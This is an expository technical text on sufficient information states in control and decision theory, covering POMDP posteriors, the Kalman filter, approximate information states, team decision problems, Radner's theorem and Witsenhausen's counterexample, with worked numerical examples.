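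The theorem shows that Zₜ is enough for choosing an action, but someone who remembers only Zₜ may be unable to compute Zₜ₊₁. Suppose someone sees one fair coin flip today and another tomorrow, and must then say whether they matched. Today's summary can be empty, because a match is equally likely whatever today's flip shows. Tomorrow's summary records whether the flips matched. These summaries meet both requirements, but someone who remembered only today's could not work out tomorrow's. If Zₜ is to serve as memory, Zₜ₊₁ must also be computable from Zₜ, the action and the new observation. Subramanian and colleagues list this as a separate condition, and prove that a summary that meets it and predicts the next observation also predicts its own next value.

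### The posterior over a hidden state

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden and can change. When the decision-maker takes action a, state s turns into s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the next observation y then has probability P(y | s′). If b(s) is the current posterior, the next one is

b′(s′) = P(y | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(y | b, a),

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

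Suppose the operator reads the original sensor once a day. Overnight, a fine machine breaks down with probability 0.1, and a faulty one stays faulty. The machine starts out equally likely to be fine or faulty, so after a reading of 1 the chance that it is fine is 0.73. Overnight this falls to 0.65. If the next reading is a 2, the products are 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 for a fine machine and 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.24 for a faulty one, so the chance that it is fine is 0.35. If the 2 had come first and the 1 second, the chance would be 0.40. When the machine's state was fixed, both orders gave 0.43 and the number of 1s was sufficient. The order matters when the machine can break down between readings, but the latest posterior still fully reflects that order.

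The posterior b is an information state because the expected payoff of an action a is Σₛ b(s) u(a, s), the probabilities of the next observation depend only on b and a, and the formula then gives the next posterior. Subramanian and colleagues credit Karl Åström's 1965 work with this reduction to a problem without hidden states, and mention Charlotte Striebel's work from the same year on sufficient statistics for control.

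As in a single decision, the best attainable payoff is a convex function of the posterior, so an action can be worth taking only for the information it provides. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, for example, describes a version of the T-maze in which the walker must first go the wrong way to read the cue.

### When the posterior is more than necessary

A summary for a single guess can merge posteriors of 0.55 and 0.95 for "left", but in a sequence of decisions this may be a mistake even if the payoffs never change. Suppose the walker later passes a second sign, which is correct 80 per cent of the time and points right. The first posterior falls to 0.23 and the second to 0.83, so the walker should turn right in the first case and left in the second.

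More generally, new evidence multiplies the odds of "left" by some number L, and the walker should turn left if the old odds exceed 1/L. Later evidence of unknown strength therefore has the same effect as the unknown running cost t in the operator's problem. If the evidence can have any strength, the walker must remember the posterior exactly. Wentworth's theorem required a rich family of later decisions, but a single decision is enough here because the later observations can vary instead.

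If no more evidence will come, one bit is enough again. The posterior can also contain details that never affect the payoff. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a state with two components, where neither the payoff nor the future of the first component depends on the second. The first component is then an information state, although it cannot predict observations of the second. In another example, an operator must decide when to reset a drifting instrument. If the chances of drifting up or down are symmetric and the payoff depends only on the error's distance from zero, the operator can forget the error's sign.

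Sometimes it is convenient to keep more than the posterior. Suppose an operator can see a machine's wear only by inspecting it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. They determine the posterior, but the operator can record them without knowing how fast the machine wears. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that, in general, the full history always suffices and a smaller sufficient state need not be unique or minimal.

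An information state can contain more than a decision-maker needs to act optimally, because it must be enough to predict the payoff of every action. If one option's payoff varies but is always the lowest, the information state must include what is needed to predict that payoff, even though a decision-maker who never takes that option can ignore it.

### Linear systems and the Kalman filter

When the state is a continuous quantity, the posterior is a whole curve, and storing it may take unlimited memory. Linear systems with normal noise are an exception. Let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature, and suppose that

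x′ = x + u + w and y = x′ + v,

where u is the heating or cooling, y is the next thermometer reading, and w and v are independent normal disturbances with variance 1. If the posterior of x is normal with mean m and variance p, the posterior of x′ is also normal. The Kalman filter gives its variance and mean:

p′ = (p + 1)/(p + 2) and m′ = m + u + p′(y − m − u).

Neither the action u nor the reading y appears in the formula for p′. Heating shifts the distribution by a known amount without changing its width, and a surprising reading reduces the variance by as much as an expected one. The controller can therefore calculate every future variance before the first reading. Here the variance settles at 0.62. Only the mean depends on the actions and readings, so the mean is all that the controller has to remember. The current mean and the action also determine the distribution of the next mean,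 because the forecast error y − m − u is normal with mean zero and variance p + 2, whatever the history.

This holds for any cost that depends on the deviation and the heating. Quadratic costs, which complete the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case, also allow estimation to be separated from control. If each step costs x² + u², the expected cost is m² + p + u², and the controller cannot change p. The controller then faces the same problem as someone who sees x directly, with m in place of x and a different amount of noise. The amount of noise does not affect the best rule in such problems, so in the long run the best choice is u = −0.62x for someone who knows x and u = −0.62m for someone who has only the readings.

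Both results depend on actions having no effect on the error variance. If strong heating made the thermometer less accurate, p would depend on past actions, and the controller would have to remember p as well as the mean. The controller might also heat less to learn more.

### Approximate information states

Computing a posterior requires a model of the hidden state, but the two requirements for an information state concern only payoffs and the summary. One can therefore measure from data how badly a summary violates them. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary an approximate information state if, for every history and action, one can use it to predict the expected payoff to within ε and the distribution of the next summary to within δ.

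Suppose each payoff lies between 0 and 1 and a payoff one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. If δ is a total variation distance, someone who plans as if the forecasts were exact loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + 2γδ/(1 − γ)²

in total discounted payoff. To see why, note that all future payoffs together are worth at most 1/(1 − γ), so a wrong forecast of the next summary changes their expected value by at most δ/(1 − γ). One step therefore adds an error of at most ε + γδ/(1 − γ), and the discounted sum over all steps is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. The planner's estimate of the best attainable payoff can be wrong by this sum, and so can the estimate of what the chosen plan will deliver, which explains the factor 2.

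With γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01 in both forecasts, the bound is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 200 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it guarantees nothing. An earlier bound for merged states was even looser, because it grew with 1/(1 − γ)³.

*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) considers methods that group histories together and improves a bound for them from an earlier version of this theory. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is also bounded for controllers that have no probabilities and plan for the worst case. *MaxIM* (2026) bounds the loss by how much of the history's mutual information with a target variable is missing from the summary. Such a bound can show that a summary is safe, but a summary that drops many bits may still cause no loss.

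#### Merging states by their consequences

A decision-maker who sees the state directly may still want a coarser description of it. Bisimulation merges two states if every action has the same payoff in both and leads to each merged group with the same probability. The group is then an information state. One can find the groups by first grouping states with the same payoffs, then splitting these groups until no further split is necessary.

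For example, a machine can be fine, have a blocked filter, have a cracked pipe or be wrecked. Running it earns 1 if it is fine and nothing otherwise. A repair always costs the same and fixes anything but a wreck. If a machine with a cracked pipe keeps running, it becomes a wreck with probability 0.05 per day. Sorting the states by payoff puts the last three in one group. The next round separates the wreck, because a repair does not make it fine. Once the wreck has its own group, the two faults differ in their chance of reaching it, so a third round separates them. If cracked pipes never wrecked the machine, the two faults would stay merged.

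Two states rarely match exactly in practice, so bisimulation metrics measure how far apart they are in payoffs and consequences. States that are close by this measure have similar best attainable payoffs. Subramanian and colleagues report that Castro and co-authors extended the exact comparison to posteriors, merging those that lead to the same probabilities of future observations and payoffs under all future actions.

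### A fixed number of bits

The posterior in a POMDP can take more and more values as observations accumulate, so a controller with finite memory usually cannot store it exactly. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, proved a lower bound on the loss of any controller with B bits of memory, not counting the current observation. They pick out posteriors that have different best actions and where any wrong action loses at least some margin. The loss is at least the product of that margin, the probability of reaching one of these posteriors, and the probability of confusing it with another. They use Fano's inequality to bound the last probability from below.

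In one of their examples the minimum loss is known exactly. An object moves at random around a circle of K positions, and the controller earns 1 whenever it names the current position. At each step a sensor shows the position with probability q and otherwise only the latest move. If 2ᴮ divides K, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K).

With eight positions, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a controller with three bits of memory loses no value, while the best one with two bits loses 2.25 out of a possible 10. A two-bit controller can keep the loss to 2.25 by remembering the position's remainder after division by 4. It can update the remainder exactly after every move, so it only has to guess between two opposite positions.

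What the bits record also matters. In another example, a hidden label is 0 or 1, with 0 more likely, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. The label occasionally changes, and the controller can see when it does. The sequences 0000001 and 1110001, if read since the last change, call for different guesses of the label, but a controller that remembers only the three readings before the current one cannot tell them apart. Because a label lasts for at most seven readings, three bits are enough for a running count of the 1s, which is optimal here.

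Kutay and colleagues also designed a method that stores one of a few representative forecasts of the hidden state, chosen partly by how much payoff is lost when two forecasts share a label. It was best or joint best of seven methods on nine of eleven test problems. On one of them, with three bits, it did as well as a planner with the full posterior, while storing a window of recent observations yielded no payoff. The evidence for the method comes from these tests, since the main upper bound on its loss requires a discount factor below about 0.01 at the setting they used.

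### Comparing sources of information over time

Blackwell's order compares sources whose signals all arrive before the decision. If signals arrive one at a time, their order can matter too. Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, found when one sequence of signals, P, is worth at least as much as another, Q, in every sequential problem, including those where the decision-maker chooses when to stop. Someone with P must be able to imitate Q at each step by drawing Q's next signal from P's signals so far and the Q signals already drawn, using a rule that does not depend on the state.

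P can be at least as good as Q after every fixed number of signals and still be worse when the operator chooses when to stop. Greenshtein's example uses two sensors, one right with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 2/3. P gives the stronger sensor's reading first, and Q gives the weaker one's first. P is better after one reading and equally good after two. But suppose the first reading is free, the second costs 0.01, running a faulty machine costs 1 and shutting down a fine one costs 0.1. If the machine is fine with probability 3/4, a good plan is to shut it down without a second reading if the first indicates a fault, and otherwise to take the second reading and run the machine only if that also indicates that it is fine. The final decisions are the same in either order, but the operator pays for a second reading 62.5 per cent of the time if the stronger sensor comes first and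 58 per cent of the time if the weaker one does. The expected loss is 0.0642 with the weaker sensor first and at least 0.0646 with the stronger one first.

With two normal measurements, taking the more accurate one first is always at least as good as taking it second. Suppose their variances are 1 and 2. The measurement with variance 1 is equivalent to two independent measurements with variance 2 each, so a decision maker who has it first can use one of these now, in place of the less accurate measurement, and save the other for the next step. Greenshtein proved that, for two independent measurements, taking the better one first is at least as good in every sequential problem if and only if it can be split in this way.

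#### Discounted problems

A weaker condition is enough if the decision-maker faces the same decision problem in every period. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, first consider a fixed state and signals that do not depend on the actions. The total payoff is a weighted sum over periods, with weights δₜ that add up to one. It equals the expected payoff from a single decision made after seeing all signals up to a period t, drawn with probability δₜ. One source is therefore worth at least as much as another in all such problems exactly when its mixture of experiments, with probabilities δₜ, ranks above the other's in the Blackwell order.

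Their introductory example has two states and two periods with equal weights. Source F gives no information in the first period and reveals the state in the second. Source G gives a signal that is right with probability 7/12 in the first period and nothing in the second. F's mixture reveals the state half the time and is otherwise blank. G's mixture is a sensor that is wrong 5/12 of the time. As with sensors A and B, the comparison depends on the error rates of the best guesses, which are 1/4 for F and 5/12 for G. F therefore ranks above G, although it is worse in the first period. The same calculation shows that F still ranks above G as long as the second period has a weight of at least 1/6.

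More patience does not always favour the same source. Suppose F reveals the state with probability 0.01 in the first of three periods and with certainty in the third, while G reveals it with probability 0.4 in the second. The share of the total weight that falls on periods when the decision-maker knows the state is:

| Weights of the three periods | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
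| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

F is better for someone very impatient and for someone very patient, and G is better in between.

If the ranking must hold for every set of weights, or if payoffs can differ between periods, the better source must rank at least as high as the other, no matter how many periods have passed. Greenshtein's condition is stricter because it covers payoffs that depend on the whole sequence of actions.

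Renou and Venel extend their theorem to states that change over time and to actions that affect later signals, as when a seller's prices determine what the seller learns about demand. In the second case, the actions a decision maker takes to imitate a rival source also change what their own source will reveal later. The same garbling rule must therefore reproduce the rival source's signals and lead to actions that keep the decision maker's own source informative enough to continue the imitation.

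## Teams whose members have different information

In all the problems so far, a single decision-maker received the signals. Firms and power grids divide both the signals and the actions among several people or controllers. Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, studied teams whose members share one payoff. Member i sees a signal xᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ), where γᵢ is the member's rule, and the team receives u(a₁, …, aₙ, s) in state s. The members can agree on their rules in advance, but each must then act only on their own signal. The value of the team's information is the highest expected payoff over all combinations of rules. An extra signal for one member never lowers this value, because the member can ignore it.

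### Improving one rule at a time

Suppose the state is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each of two members has a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The team earns 1 if both members name the state correctly and 0 otherwise. These are the expected payoffs for three of the rules each member could use:

| | Member 2 follows the sensor | Member 2 always says +1 | Member 2 always says −1 |
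|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 follows the sensor | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Member 1 always says +1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Member 1 always says −1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The remaining rule, contradicting the sensor, is always worse than following it.

A combination of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the payoff by changing only their own rule, and team optimal if no joint change can raise it. It is team optimal for both members to follow their sensors. But it is also person-by-person optimal for both to always say +1, because a member who starts to follow the sensor lowers the payoff from 0.50 to 0.40. A search that improves one rule at a time can therefore stop at this combination.

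Mahajan and Mannan (2013) point out in *Decentralized stochastic control* that a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the team optimum. For example, if two members earn 1 when both choose A, 1,000 when both choose B, and nothing when they differ, then both choosing A is a person-by-person optimum, because neither can gain by switching alone.

A member with k possible signals and m actions has mᵏ possible rules, so checking every combination of members' rules soon becomes impractical. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, even if each member acts only once.

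### Radner's theorem

The best rules are easy to find in one important case. Suppose the team's cost is a quadratic function of the actions and the state, and is strictly convex in the actions. Suppose also that the state and the signals are jointly Gaussian, and that no member's action affects another's signal. Radner proved that the optimal rules are then unique and linear, meaning that each member's action is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in that member's signal.

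For example, let x be the amount of heat that a hall needs, with mean 0 and variance 1, where negative values call for cooling. Two members at opposite ends have readings yᵢ = x + vᵢ, where the errors vᵢ are independent with variance 1. They supply amounts a₁ and a₂, and the cost is

(x − a₁ − a₂)² + a₁² + a₂².

Member 1's best action satisfies 2a₁ = E[x | y₁] − E[a₂ | y₁]. If member 2 uses the rule a₂ = cy₂, both expectations are linear in y₁ because the variables are Gaussian, and they equal y₁/2 and cy₁/2. Member 1's best action is therefore (1 − c)y₁/4. The two members use the same rule when c = (1 − c)/4, so c = 0.2. The expected cost is then 0.60, compared with 0.56 if both members could see both readings.

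So far this shows only that the rules are person-by-person optimal. To see that they are team optimal, let

e₁ = x − 2a₁ − a₂ = x − 0.4y₁ − 0.2y₂,

and define e₂ in the same way with the members exchanged. The covariance of e₁ with y₁ is 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. Now let both members change their actions by any functions δ₁(y₁) and δ₂(y₂), linear or not. The expected cost changes by

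−2E[e₁δ₁] − 2E[e₂δ₂] + E[(δ₁ + δ₂)² + δ₁² + δ₂²].

The first two terms are zero because each eᵢ has mean zero and is independent of yᵢ. The last term is positive if either member changes anything. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) proves the general theorem this way, treating the best linear rules as a projection of the action that would be ideal if the state were known.

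Radner also showed that person-by-person optimality can be enough for team optimality without Gaussian variables or quadratic costs. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes his result and a later version by Krainak and co-authors with weaker technical conditions. Both results require the cost to be convex and differentiable in the actions. Convexity alone is not enough. For example, suppose two members have the cost (a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)² + 2|a₁ − a₂|. If both choose 0, the cost is 2 and neither can reduce it alone, but it would be 0 if both chose 1.

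### One shared reading or two independent ones

The quality of each member's sensor does not determine the quality of the team's information. In the naming problem, the two members have independent sensors, each right 80 per cent of the time. If both members instead saw the reading of a single sensor with the same accuracy, each member's signal would have the same table of probabilities as before, so Blackwell's order ranks the two arrangements as equal for each member.

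In the first of two tasks, both members must name the state, as before. In the second, each member chooses a number, and the sum must estimate the state as closely as possible.

| | One shared reading | Two independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both members name the state | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared error of the sum | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The shared reading is better for the first task because the members are wrong on the same occasions, while the independent readings are better for the second because their errors partly cancel.

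With the shared reading y, the best sum is the posterior mean, 0.6y, and the mean squared error is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With independent readings, each member should choose 0.44 times their own reading. The sum is then ±0.88 if the readings agree and 0 if they don't. These are the posterior means for someone who sees both readings, so the team loses nothing in this task when members don't share their readings.

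Better sensors for every member can make a team worse off. Replacing the shared reading with independent sensors that are right 85 per cent of the time gives each member a sensor that ranks strictly above the old one in Blackwell's order. But the chance that both members name the state correctly falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The independent sensors would have to be right more than 89 per cent of the time to beat the shared one.

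### Garbling without communication

Comparing the team's pooled signals by Blackwell's order does not work either. Someone who holds both independent readings can produce the shared reading by discarding the second and copying the first. The shared reading is therefore a garbling of the pair, even though it is worth more in the naming task. The team can't carry out this garbling itself, because member 2 can't copy a reading that only member 1 has seen.

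Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extended Blackwell's theorem to teams by restricting the garblings. Each member must process their own signal separately, but the members may use a common random draw r, made without knowledge of the state or the signals. For two members, Q is a garbling of P in this sense if

Q(y₁, y₂ | s) = Σᵣ w(r) Σ P(x₁, x₂ | s) M₁(y₁ | x₁, r) M₂(y₂ | x₂, r),

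where w(r) is the probability of r and the inner sum runs over x₁ and x₂. This condition holds exactly when P is worth at least as much as Q in every team problem.

The proof follows that of Blackwell's theorem. The separation argument requires the set of tables that members with P can produce to be convex, and the common draw ensures this. Members who only need to match Q's payoff do not need the draw, because at least one value of r gives a payoff no lower than the average, and they can agree on that value in advance.

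Without the common draw, the condition would be too strict. Suppose that under Q both members see the same coin toss, independent of the state, and under P they see nothing. Q is worth no more than P in any team problem, but members who have P and randomise separately cannot reproduce Q's matching tosses.

Lehrer and colleagues also considered teams that receive advice from a mediator. In the most permissive of their four versions, the mediator may see every member's signal, as long as the advice leaves each member's beliefs about the state and the other members' signals unchanged. In this version, the garbling may process the signals jointly, provided the probability of each member's new signal depends only on that member's old signal.

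Even such uninformative advice can be valuable. Suppose each of two members sees the result of their own fair coin toss and chooses 0 or 1. The team wins if the choices match, except when both coins show heads, in which case the choices must differ. Without a mediator, the team does best by always matching, which wins three times out of four. Changing one member's choice for one coin result reverses the outcome in two of the four cases, so the number of cases won stays odd and no pair of rules can win all four. A mediator who sees both coins can give member 1 a random choice and member 2 the choice that wins with it. The advice each member receives is a fair coin toss to that member, but the team always wins.

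### What a member must keep

The posterior of the state is always a sufficient summary for a single decision-maker, but a team member may need more, because the payoff also depends on what the others will do. Suppose that, in the task where the members' choices are added to estimate the state, member 2's sensor sometimes fails and both members know when it has. The failure is unrelated to the state, so it does not change member 1's posterior. But member 1 should choose 0.6 times their own reading when member 2's sensor has failed, and 0.44 times their reading when it hasn't.

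The joint posterior of the state and the other members' signals is enough for a member to choose an optimal action, because it determines the expected payoff of each action once the others' rules are fixed. One can therefore start from any team-optimal combination of rules and replace them one member at a time with best responses that use only this posterior, without lowering the team's payoff.

### When actions affect what others see

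Radner's theorem assumes that no member's action affects another member's signal. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, asked when linear rules remain optimal without this restriction. They treat a person who acts several times as several members, so their theory also covers a single controller and its memory.

Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues describe the usual classification of teams whose members act in sequence:

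| Information structure | What a later member knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Everything that earlier members knew | One controller with perfect memory |
| Partially nested, or quasi-classical | At least what was known to those whose actions affect the member's signal | Two controllers who share their data before their actions affect each other's readings |
| Nonclassical | Not always what was known to those whose actions affect the member's signal | A controller who forgets readings on which earlier actions were based |

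Ho and Chu proved that in a partially nested team with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where signals depend linearly on earlier actions, the optimal rules are again unique and linear. Suppose member 1 reads y₁ = x + v₁ and supplies heat a₁. Member 2, who knows y₁, then reads the remaining need, y₂ = x − a₁ + v₂. If the agreed rule is a₁ = 0.3y₁ and the readings are y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0.5, member 2 can calculate a₁ = 0.6 and add it to y₂ to get x + v₂ = 1.1. Whatever rule member 1 uses, member 2's information is therefore equivalent to y₁ and x + v₂, neither of which depends on anyone's action.

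With more members, one can remove the effects of actions from the signals in the same way, starting with the members who act first. This produces a static team, so Radner's theorem applies. The team's optimal rules are linear in the adjusted signals and remain linear when written in terms of the original signals.

The reduction to a static team does not depend on the payoff, and it can also work for nonlinear systems if members can still undo the effects of earlier actions. However, it requires deterministic rules. Ho and Chu note that opponents in a game may need to randomise, so knowing what another player knew is not enough to deduce what that player did.

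Partial nesting often requires much less communication than full sharing. Suppose two controllers run coupled systems, and each one's action affects the other's readings one step later. Sharing all readings with a one-step delay is then enough to satisfy partial nesting. If a third system affects the first only through the second, the first controller can wait two steps for the third's data. In a chain of command where superiors' actions affect only their subordinates, colleagues at the same level don't need to communicate with each other.

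The reduction fails if member 2 does not know y₁. Member 2 then cannot calculate a₁, so the information in y₂ depends on member 1's rule. A nonlinear rule can make y₂ non-Gaussian, and the expected cost need not be convex in member 1's rule. Member 1 may also have a reason to choose actions that pass information to member 2. Linear rules can then be suboptimal, as Witsenhausen's counterexample shows.

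### A coordinator who sees only the shared data

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a method for nonclassical teams that share some of their data. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all members know. The coordinator gives each member a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible private record. If the coordinator chose the actions directly, the members' private data would go unused.

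In the simplest example, two members both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A member's rule must specify an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each member has 16 possible rules and the team has 256 pairs of rules. Once the coordinator knows the common bit, each member's prescription needs to cover only the two values of the private bit, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions. The expected cost is a sum of one term for each value of the common bit, and the coordinator can minimise the terms separately, so it needs to check only 32 pairs of prescriptions instead of 256 pairs of rules.

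If the team acts repeatedly, the coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the system's state together with the members' private records, the observations are newly shared data, and the actions are prescriptions. The coordinator's posterior over this hidden state is an information state, as in any POMDP. Every member can compute the posterior from the shared data and the agreed plan, then look up their own prescription, so the team doesn't need a real coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan explain that an information state used to plan for the whole team must be known to all members, because otherwise they could not all follow the same plan.

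In a simplified version of their example, two devices send packets over one channel that is never busy with other traffic. Each device can store one packet and sees only its own store, but both see who transmitted. Each transmission subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and each packet that gets through adds 1. If both transmit at once, neither packet gets through.

Packets arrive at the two devices independently, so whatever rule one device follows, the other loses nothing by forgetting what its store contained earlier. Each device's private record is therefore a single bit, and the coordinator only has to decide which devices should transmit if they have a packet. If each store is full with probability 0.3, the expected payoff in that step is 0.36 when both are allowed to transmit and 0.27 when only one is. If the probability is 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.16 with both and 0.72 with one.

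The prescriptions also determine what the devices learn from each other's behaviour. If a device was told to send any packet it had and stayed silent, its store must have been empty. If it was told to wait, its silence reveals nothing. After a collision, both devices know that both stores are full, so the plan should let only one of them transmit next.

The method becomes expensive when private records are long. Suppose two members each take one binary reading per step, choose between two actions, and share their data after a delay. At each posterior, the coordinator has this many options:

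| Delay in steps | Possible private records per member | Prescriptions per member | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | About 4.3 billion |

If the members share everything immediately, a prescription is just an action and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. If they never share anything, the coordinator has no data and must plan every rule in advance. The private records also keep growing, and so does the number of prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues therefore assume that members store their private data according to a fixed protocol. For problems without a final step, Mahajan and Mannan also require a fixed limit on the number of possible private records.

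## Witsenhausen's counterexample

Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) described a team of two with a linear system, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise for which linear rules are far from optimal. The team is not partially nested, because the second member does not know what the first knew.

The first controller sees a number x₀, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and shifts it to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second sees y = x₁ + v, where v is independent normal noise with variance 1, and chooses u₂. Together they want to minimise the expected value of

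k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The first controller has exact information, but every move it makes adds to the cost, while the second can act without adding to the cost but has only a noisy reading. If the second controller also knew x₀, it could calculate x₁ from the agreed rule and set u₂ = x₁. The first controller could then do nothing, and the cost would be zero.

Without x₀, the second controller cannot remove the effect of u₁ from its reading, so the structure is nonclassical. The first action both moves the state and affects what the second controller can learn from y. Control engineers call this second effect signalling. A single controller with full memory does not need to signal, because it already knows everything its earlier actions could convey.

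Linear rules can be optimal even when the first controller can signal to the second. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are optimal in a family of similar problems if the cost contains no product of the two actions, according to *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026). For example, if the second controller had to estimate x₀, the cost would be k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)², and linear rules would be optimal. In the counterexample, the second controller must estimate x₁, which the first controller can move to a value that is easy to guess.

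### Linear rules and the sign rule

Suppose the first controller uses the linear rule x₁ = αx₀. Then x₁ is normal with variance α²s², and the second controller's best estimate is y multiplied by α²s²/(1 + α²s²). The total expected cost is

k²s²(1 − α)² + α²s²/(1 + α²s²).

The standard test case is k = 0.2 and s = 5, so that k²s² = 1. The cost then has two equally low minima of 0.96, at α = 0.958, where the first controller leaves the state almost unchanged, and at α = 0.042, where it removes nearly all of it. Doing nothing gives a cost of 25/26, or about 0.962, so linear signalling gains almost nothing. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the best linear cost is 1 − k² whenever ks = 1 and k is below ½.

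Now let the first controller move every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative one to −5. The average size of x₀ is 5√(2/π), or 3.99, so the first action costs

0.04 × (25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25) = 0.404.

The two possible values of x₁ are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so the second controller almost never confuses them. Its best estimate of x₁ is 5 tanh(5y), which is nearly always close to +5 or −5. The remaining error adds only 0.00002, for a total of 0.40425, less than half the total for the best linear strategy. Moving x₀ to ±3.99 instead lowers the total to 0.365.

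Witsenhausen proved that nonlinear rules beat all linear ones for some values of k and s. If ks stays equal to 1 while k shrinks towards zero, the best linear cost approaches 1, but the cost of moving x₀ to ±s stays near 0.404. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, also credit Witsenhausen with proving that an optimal pair of rules exists and that its cost is at most the smaller of 1 and k²s². The controllers can achieve a cost of 1 by leaving x₀ alone and setting u₂ = y, and k²s² by cancelling x₀ completely.

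### Why the problem is not convex

In a convex problem, the average of two optimal rules is also optimal. Here, the average of the first controller's two best linear rules is α = 0.5, which has a total cost of 1.11 even with the best response from the second controller. The first controller's control cost is a quarter of what it would be if it cancelled x₀, but x₁ still has a variance of 6.25, and the second controller's error is almost as large as if the first had done nothing.

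The total cost depends only on the distribution that the first controller gives to x₁, as Lu and Li explain, following Wu and Verdú. For any target distribution, the cheapest way to reach it is to keep the order of the numbers, so that a larger x₀ never leads to a smaller x₁. The average squared distance moved is then the squared Wasserstein distance W² between the two distributions, a standard measure from the theory of optimal transport. The problem is therefore to choose a distribution Q for x₁ that minimises

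k²W²(P, Q) + mmse(Q),

where P is the distribution of x₀ and mmse(Q) is the smallest mean squared error with which anyone can estimate x₁ from y.

The first term is convex in Q. The second is concave because, if a coin toss decides which of two distributions x₁ comes from, an estimator without access to the result can do no better on average than one with access to it. Their sum can therefore have many separate minima.

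This makes it easy to get stuck when improving one rule at a time. Telsang and colleagues derive two equations that an optimal pair must satisfy, one for each controller's best response to the other. In the test case, these equations have at least three solutions, not the unique one they state. If either controller's rule is linear, the other's best response is linear too, and three linear pairs satisfy both equations, with α equal to 0.958, 0.303 and 0.042. Their costs are 0.96, 1.18 and 0.96, and neither controller can improve any of them alone.

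### Rules with more steps

The sign rule wastes effort by moving small and very large values of x₀ a long way. With more levels, the first controller can move x₀ to the nearest one. Suppose the levels are evenly spaced a distance d apart, and the second controller chooses the level nearest to y. The first action costs about k²d²/12. The second controller is wrong when the noise exceeds d/2 in size, and its error is then almost always d. For the test case this gives:

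| Distance between levels | Cost of first action | Cost of final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.394 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 0.213 | 0.004 | 0.217 |

Closer levels are cheaper to reach but harder to tell apart.

Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that nonlinear rules can outperform the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, with k = 0.01 and s = 100, a rule with levels 10 apart has a total cost of about 0.0009, compared with 0.9999 for the best linear rule.

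Researchers have used the test case as a benchmark for numerical methods for decades. Deng and Ho reached a cost of 0.1926 with a stepped rule, and Baglietto and co-authors reached 0.1701 with a neural network. Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 with seven levels, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, by Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, lowered the cost to 0.16692462. They first reported this result at a conference in 2011 and included it again in a 2012 version of the paper.

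Karlsson and colleagues assumed nothing about the rules' shape except symmetry around zero. They restricted x₁ to a grid and improved the two rules in turn. To avoid poor local minima, they started with k = 3, where the first controller should hardly act, and gradually lowered k to 0.2. Steps appeared when k reached about 0.4 to 0.6. They then refined the grid from 201 to 12,801 points. Their best rule has four levels for positive x₀ and four for negative. The cost of a rule with seven levels, one at zero and three on each side, is only 0.000001 higher.

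Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose later reduced the cost slightly further using deterministic annealing, which starts with random rules and gradually removes the randomness. Telsang and colleagues report a cost of 0.166927 from 600,000 random samples, which is not an improvement. Sampling error makes comparisons at this precision unreliable, since the same simulations give 0.9587 for the best linear rule instead of 0.96.

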